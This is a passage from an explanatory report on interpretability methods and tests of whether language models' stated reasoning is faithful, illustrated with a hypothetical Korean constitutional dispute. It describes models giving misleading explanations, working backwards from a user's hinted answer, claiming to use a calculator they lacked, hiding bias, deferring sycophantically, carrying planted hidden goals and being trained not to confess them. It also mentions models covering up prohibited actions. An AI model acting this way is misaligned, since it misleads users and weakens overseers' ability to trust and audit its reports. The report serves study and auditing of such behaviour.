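The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by changing that model's activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features in the model itself weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming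 a capital. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined a two-step inference with a plain association. A model could likewise reach a legal verdict partly by reasoning about what the Act says and partly by associating certain officials with certain conclusions.

On the website Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations describe how they replicated and extended the attribution graph method. Outsiders would still need Google's help to build a graph for the answer Lee posted.

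### An answer worked backwards from the user's

The closest example to motivated legal reasoning that researchers have traced inside a model involves arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot calculate that cosine, at least not directly. The user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer 4.

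The graph showed that the model got its intermediate result, 0.8, by working backwards from the user's answer. Features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the "8". The model's written steps ran in the opposite order and looked like a calculation. The true cosine (in radians) is about 0.755, so a reader with a calculator might have put the 0.8 down to rounding.

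When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model consistently wrote reasoning that ended at the new one. On a problem the model could do, which required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. In a third case, the user asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer. The model claimed to use a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues add that the model may have done some calculation that their method missed.

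The same thing could happen in a constitutional argument like the one in Lee's post, which needs a premise about what supervision involves. A model working backwards from a verdict for attendance would supply whatever premise leads to it, such as that a president cannot supervise an official he has to keep out of meetings. The premise would appear before the verdict in the text and look like a reason for it.

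A premise picked to reach a verdict for attendance would be much harder to detect than the 0.8. Only 0.8 gives 4 when multiplied by 5, and the researchers could recognize the features for the division. Many premises lead to a verdict for attendance, and there may be no equally recognizable feature for picking one of them. The researchers also chose the arithmetic prompt with a clear guess about what they would find, while an investigator examining an ordinary legal answer would have much less to go on.

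The graph also leaves out why the model relied on the user's answer, which is the most important part for Na's complaint about a biased question. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy or to using hints might be involved, but attention brought the hint into the calculation, and their method copies attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues show how serious this gap can be with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers had to investigate further by hand to find features that seem to mark the correct option.

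Later work has begun to fill this gap. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features detecting harm interacted with features for refusal and reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. They call the work preliminary, and a two-option question is far simpler than an opinion about the separation of powers. Still, they explained how a remark about the user's intentions changed the model's answer to the same question, and attention was central to the explanation.

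### Turning activations into sentences

Attribution graphs take a lot of expert labor to read. Some newer methods translate activations into words instead. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe improvements to one called the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. An investigator could ask such a system whether the user seemed to be a government official, but the question would suggest an answer. The system could then give a plausible answer that wasn't based on the activations.

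Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid asking a question. They make two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs describing it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only that description and tries to recover the original activation. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction:

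share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ variance of the original activations)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The systems in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions included facts about users that the text only implied, such as their gender or occupation, so the method may help investigate whether a president's office affected an answer.

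A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The descriptions contained false claims about the text the model had read at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. One description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a specific set of royal annals. Most false claims were similarly wrong in detail but related to the subject. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more reliable than ones that appeared once.

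This pattern of errors is awkward for legal use. A constitutional lawyer would need a description such as "the model relied on Article 11 and discounted Article 12(4)", which would be less reliable than "the model was concerned with presidential power".

One way the researchers check a description, beyond judging whether it is plausible, is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a standing instruction indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. Odd numbers became much more common, and a random change had less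 effect. So the description had captured an influence on the answer that the model's own text left out. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behavior, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

Another check uses a different method on the same case. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.

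A description is harder to check when nobody can observe what it is about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether a model represented itself as being in a test. They varied how likely this was by comparing tests with real use, by steering the model, and by rewriting test questions to look more natural. The descriptions generally changed as expected, even when the model wrote nothing about being tested. A researcher could check the description "the user is a politician seeking support" in the same way, by making the user's office more or less obvious and seeing whether the descriptions change to match. This would test whether the model represented the user's office. She would then have to edit that representation to find out whether it affected the verdict.

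The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can add inferences that were not in the activation it describes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the method, advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming them independently before fully trusting them. It also reports a game in which AI auditors had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. For auditors without access to the training data, the descriptions raised the success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, so most attempts still failed.

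### Propositions, inferences and weights

Even a perfect list of the topics active in a model would not be a legal argument. "President", "supervise" and "agency" could all be active whether the model represents that the president supervises the agency or that the agency supervises the president. The topics would also be the same whether the claim is that supervision requires a seat at Cabinet or that it doesn't.

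The philosopher David Chalmers addresses this problem in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the Act lets the agency's head attend. People take different attitudes to propositions. They may believe one, want it to be true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers proposes that researchers aim for "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes to the propositions that matter for what it is doing. A log for the Cabinet question might look like this (the entries are invented):

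- Believes, with probability 0.95, that the president supervises the agency.
- Believes, with probability 0.6, that supervision includes deciding who attends Cabinet.
- Supposes, while describing the objection, that attendance puts pressure on investigators.

Recording the model's attitude toward each claim matters a great deal in law, because a good legal opinion includes arguments that its author rejects, and a list of active features would not distinguish those from the claims the model relied on. Language models may not have beliefs, but the log could still be useful if it recorded states that play a similar role in producing answers.

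Natural language autoencoders partly help because they describe activations in sentences, which can express propositions. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, these descriptions cover what an activation encodes at one point and give no insight into the algorithm the model is running. An attribution graph traces influence from one feature to the next, but its labels are mostly topics and words rather than propositions. To reconstruct a legal inference, researchers would need both kinds of information to show that the model represented the premise about supervision, that it represented the conclusion, and that its representation of the premise helped produce that of the conclusion.

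They would also need weights. Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb offer a way to think about these weights in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025). Their method gives each neuron a "reasons vector" and calculates how strongly the neuron supports various propositions, such as that an image shows the digit 2 or that a text expresses a negative sentiment. One neuron can support several propositions to different degrees, so the method does not limit it to a single label. When they changed neurons' activity on the basis of these vectors, the networks' outputs changed as expected.

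Their approach is partly Bayesian. Bayesians commonly express the strength of a reason by how much it changes the odds of a proposition. Suppose a model starts with even odds that attendance is lawful. One consideration triples the odds to 3 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. An independent consideration on the other side then halves the odds to 1.5 to 1, which lowers the probability to 60%. Lee and Na could see from a report in this form how strongly each consideration had counted, which they couldn't learn from a list of topics.

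Tracing how a model computed an answer is much easier for digits than for constitutional law. Researchers can collect thousands of images that people agree show a 2 and see which neurons respond to them. People don't agree on the answers to contested legal questions, so researchers could only measure how far a neuron pushes the model toward the verdicts of a particular court or school of lawyers. The reasons they found would then be relative to that court or school.

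The attribution graph contributions in the table above, 1.0 for supervision and 0.6 for independence, measure the sizes of effects on one feature, for one prompt, with attention held fixed. They don't show that supervision outweighed independence in the legal sense. A lawyer who says that one consideration outweighs another usually implies something about other cases, for example that a somewhat greater threat to independence would have changed the result. To find out whether the model behaves that way, researchers would have to vary the strength of the threat across many versions of the question.

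### What the substitute leaves out

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. How much these errors limit tracing varies from graph to graph. In a sample graph from the small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace why the model refused. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

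An incomplete explanation can still contain the step that matters. The researchers could establish, without a full account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, that the user's "4" produced the 0.8, because suppressing the relevant features in the original model changed its response. The gaps are a much bigger problem for anyone trying to show that something did not influence a model. If the graph for a legal answer contains no sign of the user's politics, they may still have influenced the answer through an error node or through attention.

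Considerations that played no part in an answer are also hard to find. Graphs normally contain only active features, but a model may reach a verdict because something kept an objection from becoming active. Ameisen and colleagues found a case of this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Features for "can't answer" are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. A similar comparison could work for the Cabinet question, using one prompt in which the model raises the independence of investigators and another in which it doesn't. But the investigator would first have to know which objection was missing.

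### Several explanations for one behavior

The substitute may also reach the same output by a different route. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps in a graph built with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version merges repeated steps, which makes the graph easier to read, but it also hid a chain, visible in the other version, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept reinforcing each other. If the original model contains that chain, the more readable graph misrepresents how the model works. In a graph of a legal answer, merging steps could make a chain of inferences look like a direct association, or make the two impossible to tell apart.

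Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. One such function reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. A network could compute this by checking that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or by checking separately whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on. These two algorithms give the same results, and looking inside the network often didn't show which one it used. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behavior, one part could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network by the usual tests.

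Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Whether that is good enough depends on what someone wants to know. Two explanations of the Cabinet verdict may differ on whether it came from the text of the Act or from settled practice, yet both imply that removing the user's office would have reversed it. Either would then be enough to assess Na's charge of bias, but neither would be enough for a court that wanted to know the verdict's legal basis. The networks in the study were also tiny, so its results don't establish how many rival explanations would survive in a large language model.

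*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, identifies a related difficulty. Researchers often explain a network by causal abstraction, matching its activations to the steps of a simpler algorithm. They test the match by swapping activations. If one stands for "the state is Texas", replacing it with the one for California should change the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding step changes the algorithm's output. Replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a test of this kind.

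The matching requires a map from activations to steps, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map may be. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They also demonstrate this on untrained language models with random parameters. The models could not correctly complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but the maps matched them perfectly to an algorithm that can, so the ability to do the task came from the maps.

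If any map is allowed, one lawyer could show that a model had followed an originalist argument and another could show that the same model had followed a living constitutionalist one. Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only simple maps, such as the directions that probes use. This restriction is sensible, but it assumes that models store information in a simple form, which also needs evidence. Fixing the map in advance and testing it on new questions would also help, since a map fitted only to a few Korean examples would probably fail on a dispute from another year.

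### Long answers and human labels

An attribution graph explains one token, while a published legal answer may have several hundred. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. At 200 nodes per graph, someone would have to interpret 80,000 nodes for a 400-token answer. A natural language autoencoder that wrote a description of about 500 tokens for each token of the same answer would produce 200,000 tokens of text for a single layer. AI systems can search and summarize this text, but their summaries would need checking too.

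Investigators can avoid most of this work by tracing only the tokens that matter. Lindsey and colleagues traced refusals from their first word because Claude 3.5 Haiku nearly always begins them with "I". For the HuffPost reporter's two answers, the obvious place to start would be the first token at which the answers took different sides. The token that states the verdict isn't always the important one, though, because a model may have argued for three paragraphs before writing "unconstitutional". The graph for that word would mostly lead back to those paragraphs, and the investigator would need further graphs to find out where they came from.

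People also have to label the features, and they make mistakes even with features for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues could check addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that their first labels, based on reading examples, were often wrong. They had labeled one feature as responding to any sum ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Legal ideas have no complete set of cases to check against. A feature labeled "independence of investigators" might actually respond to criticism of the government, which appears in many of the same texts.

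Features can also be too narrow for the labels people want. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. If even "during" is spread over many features, then "separation of powers" surely is, and someone has to decide which features to group under that name. Lindsey and colleagues reduce the risk of choosing badly by fixing labels and groups before they run their interventions, so that a bad label can lead to a failed prediction. In a political dispute, each side could propose its own labels, and the researchers could test which labels better predict the model's answers to new questions.

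### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic, which developed most of these methods, announced on 3 December 2026 that fully explaining how models work is no longer its first priority in interpretability. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), its interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term program of taking models apart into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text has been more practical.

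Lindsey also gives reasons related to the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people catch less by reading what it writes. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

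Anthropic now bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A monitor can be useful even if it misses many problems, because other safeguards may catch them and each correct warning gives people something to investigate. But someone who cites a model's constitutional opinion as well reasoned needs an account of the model's reasoning, which the absence of a warning does not provide. The two leading teams have made such accounts a lower priority.

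## Testing whether the reasoning in one constitutional case is faithful

A researcher can test whether a model's stated reason was its real one without fully understanding how the model works. If the reason was real, changing it should change the verdict, and changing things the explanation leaves out should not. Suppose an open model answers that the heads of the two Korean agencies may lawfully attend Cabinet because Article 11 of the Government Organization Act puts them under the president's supervision. The test of that answer below is a hypothetical example with invented results, but researchers have used each of its steps on other questions.

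### Predictions from the stated reason

If Article 11 excluded investigating agencies from the president's supervision, the model should no longer find attendance lawful. Its verdict should stay the same if the president belonged to the other party, or if the user seemed to want the opposite answer.

The researcher writes a neutral prompt that contains the legal provisions and asks whether attendance is lawful. She then changes one thing at a time and runs each version 100 times:

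| Version of the prompt | Runs that return "lawful" (invented) | Stated reason predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, real Article 11 | 65% | |
| Article 11 rewritten to exclude investigating agencies | 10% | A change |
| President from the other party | 60% | No change |
| Friendly wording: the user seems to want "lawful" | 90% | No change |
| Hostile wording: the user seems to want "unlawful" | 40% | No change |

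The statute mattered, as the opinion implies, and the president's party made little difference. But the results differed by 50 points between friendly and hostile wording, and the opinion doesn't mention the user's wishes. With 100 runs per version, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The model may have memorized the real Act, so the prompt has to tell it to treat the edited text as the law. The verdict might also stay the same when Article 11 is changed because the separate provision on attendance supports it, so the researcher should change each provision alone and then both together. Changing the president's party is awkward because the model may know who the president is. The researcher could set the dispute in an invented country, but the model might then handle it differently from the Korean dispute.

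Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated experiments of this kind in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, picks out unexpected behavior and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The researchers counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed the rate by 15 or less. By that rule, the statute and the user's wishes affected the Cabinet verdict, but the president's party didn't. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars.

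The percentages describe a tendency across many runs, but they also limit how likely it is that the wording determined a single posted answer. Suppose a user asked with friendly wording and got "lawful". That verdict appears in 90 of 100 friendly runs and 65 of 100 neutral runs, so at least 25 of the 90 must depend on the friendly wording. At most 35 do, because only 35 neutral runs gave a different verdict. The chance that this user's verdict depended on the friendly wording is therefore between 28% (25 ÷ 90) and 39% (35 ÷ 90). Running the two prompts more often would not narrow that range.

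### Comparing what mattered with what the model mentioned

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned the comparison between causes and explanations into a score. They break a question into concepts, such as a job candidate's age or gender, and have another model rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the average distance between the model's answers before and after the change. For a question with two possible answers, the distance is:

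D = p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Here q is the probability of one answer to the original question, and p is its probability after the change. D is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The method also measures how often the model's explanations imply that each concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' effects, so it is high if the model mostly cites the concepts that mattered.

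In one of their examples, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

Matton and colleagues measured the faithfulness of three models' explanations on 30 questions designed to expose social bias and 30 medical exam questions, collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on the bias questions and 0.50 on the medical ones, GPT-4o 0.56 and 0.34, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and 0.30. The margins of error were wide, and these models are now old.

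For the Cabinet question, the effects follow from the percentages in the table above, and the mention rates are invented:

| Concept | Effect on the verdict | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of Article 11 | 0.66 | 95% |
| President's party | 0.01 | 2% |
| User's apparent wish | 0.15 | 0% |

The correlation is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, even though the explanations never mention a factor that moved the verdict by 50 points. The large effect of Article 11, which the explanations do cite, dominates the score. Anyone investigating Na's complaint about a biased question should therefore rely on the last row, not the overall score. Matton and colleagues' results support checking individual rows. GPT-3.5 had the best score on the bias questions, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out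 the effect of safety training, which seems to have made the model decline to choose between people when a question mentioned their social identity.

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps someone predict the model's behavior. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. A person reads the question, the answer and the explanation, then predicts how the model would answer a related question. An explanation is precise if those predictions are correct, and general if it allows predictions about questions the person hasn't seen. If it allows no prediction about a question, that question doesn't count against its precision. An opinion could therefore score as perfectly precise because readers correctly predict how the model interprets statutes, even if it doesn't help them predict whether the model flatters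 users.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, improved the test by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of related questions, with five other models making the predictions. The models' explanations achieved 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, achieves 30%. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar before-and-after test with people as well as models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results of that test as positive.

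This is evidence that models' explanations are informative, but it is weakest on the kind of question that matters for constitutional reasoning. The average gain was only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, the lowest of the seven subjects. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

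An explanation can also be useful without describing what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. For the Gemini 3 models, the gain fell only from 32.9% to 30.2%. Most of the predictive value apparently came from having a competent explanation of the answer. A good lawyer's opinion might likewise predict many of a model's verdicts even if the model reached them another way.

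### Finding the route inside the model

The edited prompts show that the user's apparent wish changed the verdict but not how it did so. The researcher therefore looks for a user-agreement direction, a concept direction that goes with siding with the user, and removes it while the model answers. Suppose friendly wording now produces "lawful" in 75% of runs and hostile wording in 55%, so the gap falls from 50 points to 20:

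share carried by the direction = (50 − 20) ÷ 50 = 60%

This calculation is called mediation analysis because it estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. The margin of error around the 60% estimate runs from roughly 33% to 87% with 100 runs per version, and narrows to about 51% to 69% with 1,000.

The figure also means little unless random directions fail to produce the same drop, and the obvious control is too easy to pass. In an activation of 2,048 numbers, a random direction typically accounts for about 2% of the activation's length, so removing one changes almost nothing. A random push of equal size, the usual control for steering, is a fairer comparison. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models choose which language to write in, uses that control and also offers a gentler way of removing a direction:

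h′ = h − ((h − μ) · u)u

Here μ is the average activation and u is the direction, scaled to a length of one. The formula removes only the departure from the average along u, so the model's tendency to agree with people stays at its ordinary level instead of varying with the prompt.

Random changes of the right size can also have some effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports testing three random directions on 300 two-option questions. In a model with three billion parameters, they shifted the log-odds of a sycophantic answer by between −0.22 and +0.13. The largest shift would lower the probability of such an answer from 50% to about 45%. Some of the directions also pushed the model towards the letter A or B whatever the options were, so a careful researcher would alternate which letter stands for "lawful".

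She also has to check that removing the direction hasn't damaged the model. A model that answered at random would show no gap between friendly and hostile wording, so the formula would attribute 100% of the original gap to the direction. To rule this out, she repeats the change to Article 11 with the direction removed. If the change still moves the verdict by about 55 points, the model still responds to the law's text. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives some reason to expect this result. It found that researchers could increase sycophantic agreement in three models without affecting genuine agreement, where the user is right.

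That leaves 20 points of the gap unexplained. They might come from a second direction, or from the wording if the friendly version contained a legal argument that the hostile one lacked. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) found a similar remainder in real models. Its sycophancy direction could control behavior but captured only part of what changed when a prompt naturally induced sycophancy. The researcher could look for the rest by replacing all activations at one layer with those from the neutral prompt. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) did this in a Llama model and reduced sycophancy by 36%. The reverse replacement induced sycophancy.

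The direction also has to capture deference to the user on constitutional questions, which a direction found with factual questions may miss. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines cases where a model abandons a correct, verifiable answer to match a user's false opinion. Nobody can identify such cases on a contested question, because it has no agreed answer. The researcher could test the direction on another Korean dispute. Yi reports that the opposition leader Jang Dong-hyeok asked Gemini about President Lee's suspended criminal trials and was told, "Of course they should resume." If the direction reflects deference to the user, removing it should also narrow the gap between the model's answers to friendly and hostile versions of that question.

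She can't skip the removal and just read the activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behavior. The agent did no better when it could also use sparse autoencoder features, natural language autoencoders, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. The natural language descriptions almost always covered both the edited concept and the behavior, but they included an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. They excluded tools that alter activations because using one is close to running the experiment, so their result isn't evidence against removing a direction.

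### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a second model passes, with no large gap for the user's wishes or the president's party. This result is more reassuring if the test usually catches problems. Assume, again with invented numbers, that before the test there is a 30% chance that politics influenced the answer and the explanation didn't disclose it. The test detects 70% of such cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. It could raise a false alarm if the friendly wording happened to include a better legal argument, and it could miss a problem if politics influenced the answer through a cue that nobody varied.

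Out of 1,000 such answers, 300 have an undisclosed influence, of which the test catches 210 and misses 90. Of the 700 without one, it passes 630 and wrongly flags 70:

P(influence | clean result) = 90 ÷ (90 + 630) = 12.5%

P(influence | alarm) = 210 ÷ (210 + 70) = 75%

A clean result reduces the suspicion considerably, but one answer in eight that passes still has an undisclosed political influence. The reassurance fades as the detection rate falls:

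| Detection rate | Chance of influence after a clean result | Chance of influence after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 79% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 30% | 25% | 56% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |

At a detection rate of 10%, the test reports an influence equally often whether or not there is one, so its result provides no evidence either way.

Lee's supporters and Na's would disagree about the starting 30%. Someone who starts at 10% ends at about 4% after a clean result, while someone who starts at 60% ends at 33%. They can still agree that a clean result divides the odds of an influence by three. A second clean result would divide the odds by three again only if the second test doesn't tend to miss the same cases as the first, so rewording the same friendly and hostile prompts would probably add very little.

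### Learning the detection rate from planted biases

Nobody can measure a detection rate on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of their answers have hidden influences. Researchers instead train a model to have a hidden goal or bias, then ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. In the best-known exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is 75%, but with only four teams the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

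*AuditBench* repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One behavior was subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another was deferring to users who were wrong. They planted each behavior in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, and trained the models not to confess using two methods. The combinations produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

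The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which didn't use activations, raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the target model to continue. Activation-based tools raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. Steering towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models falsely reported having faults. The average rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest.

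In the Cabinet calculation, a detection rate of 58.0% would leave a 17% chance of undisclosed influence after a clean result, and a rate of 22.2% would leave 27%, only slightly below the 30% before the test. This comparison somewhat understates how well the Cabinet test would do, because testing for a named influence is easier than finding an unknown one. Every model in *AuditBench* also had a planted behavior, so its success rates don't provide the false alarm rate that the calculation needs.

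A tool's average success rate can also obscure how well it detects the influence that matters. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of earlier conversations designed to expose bad behavior. Its overall success rate fell to 30.9%, but it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. The summaries would therefore be the better tool for Na's complaint.

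Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used a design that would suit the Cabinet question well. They trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, such as favoring a low dose if the patient was Asian. Each bias had a set of questions with the trigger and a matching set without it. A model counted as successfully trained only if it gave the biased answer often on the first set and rarely on the second. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

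The auditor's success with text alone correlated at 0.79 with how often the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. A detection rate measured on models that often mention their bias will therefore overstate how well the auditor can detect undisclosed influence. The training method also matters. Wang and colleagues found that some models with planted behaviors in earlier studies had lost some general ability, and that one interpretability tool tended to recover the planted behavior less well from those models. This is a correlation, so the loss of ability may not be the cause.

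To measure the rates for the Cabinet test, researchers could make 40 copies of the open model. They would train 20 to favor the user's side on constitutional questions and give the other 20 similar training without the bias. Investigators who didn't know which copies were biased would then test them all. If they flagged 14 of the biased copies and 2 of the others, the rates would be the 70% and 10% assumed above. But with so few copies, the true rates could plausibly be as bad as 46% and 32%. At those rates, the chance of influence would be 25% after a clean result and only 38% after an alarm.

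Even a large study of planted biases may overstate how well a test works on ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training tends to leave unusual concepts in a model's activations, which investigators can spot because nothing in the prompt explains them. The natural behaviors in their study came from something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. A user's political sympathies would also be in the prompt, so finding them in the model's activations would be weak evidence that they influenced its answer.

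### What would void the result

A faithful explanation from one version of a model does not establish that the next version's explanations will be faithful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o came from the same company, yet Matton and colleagues found that their explanations left out different influences on their answers. Testing an open model cannot establish that Gemini's explanations are faithful either, and a test of Gemini would have to use the version that answered Lee.

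The company's standing instructions, which users usually can't see, could also change the result. When Karvonen and colleagues investigated why a model had helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight, they traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". An instruction to be agreeable or to avoid criticizing governments could matter just as much in a constitutional dispute, and a researcher who left it out would be testing a different system from the one people use.

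Personalization causes a similar problem, because the system may add stored information about the user to the prompt. One of the *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation, and none of the activation-based tools helped. If a chatbot treated a president's account differently, tests run from a researcher's account could all fail to detect it.

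Finally, the result is void if someone chose the tests after seeing the answers. Suppose the president's opponents run ten independent tests, each with a 10% false alarm rate, on a model that politics does not influence. They have a 65% chance of getting at least one alarm to publish (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If politics does influence the model and each test detects this 70% of the time, his supporters have a 97% chance of getting at least one clean result (1 − 0.7¹⁰). To prevent this, the researchers should settle the wordings, thresholds, number of runs and method of finding the direction beforehand, and publish every result. Each party could write half of the wordings before anyone runs the model.

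## Why a faithful explanation does not make an answer right

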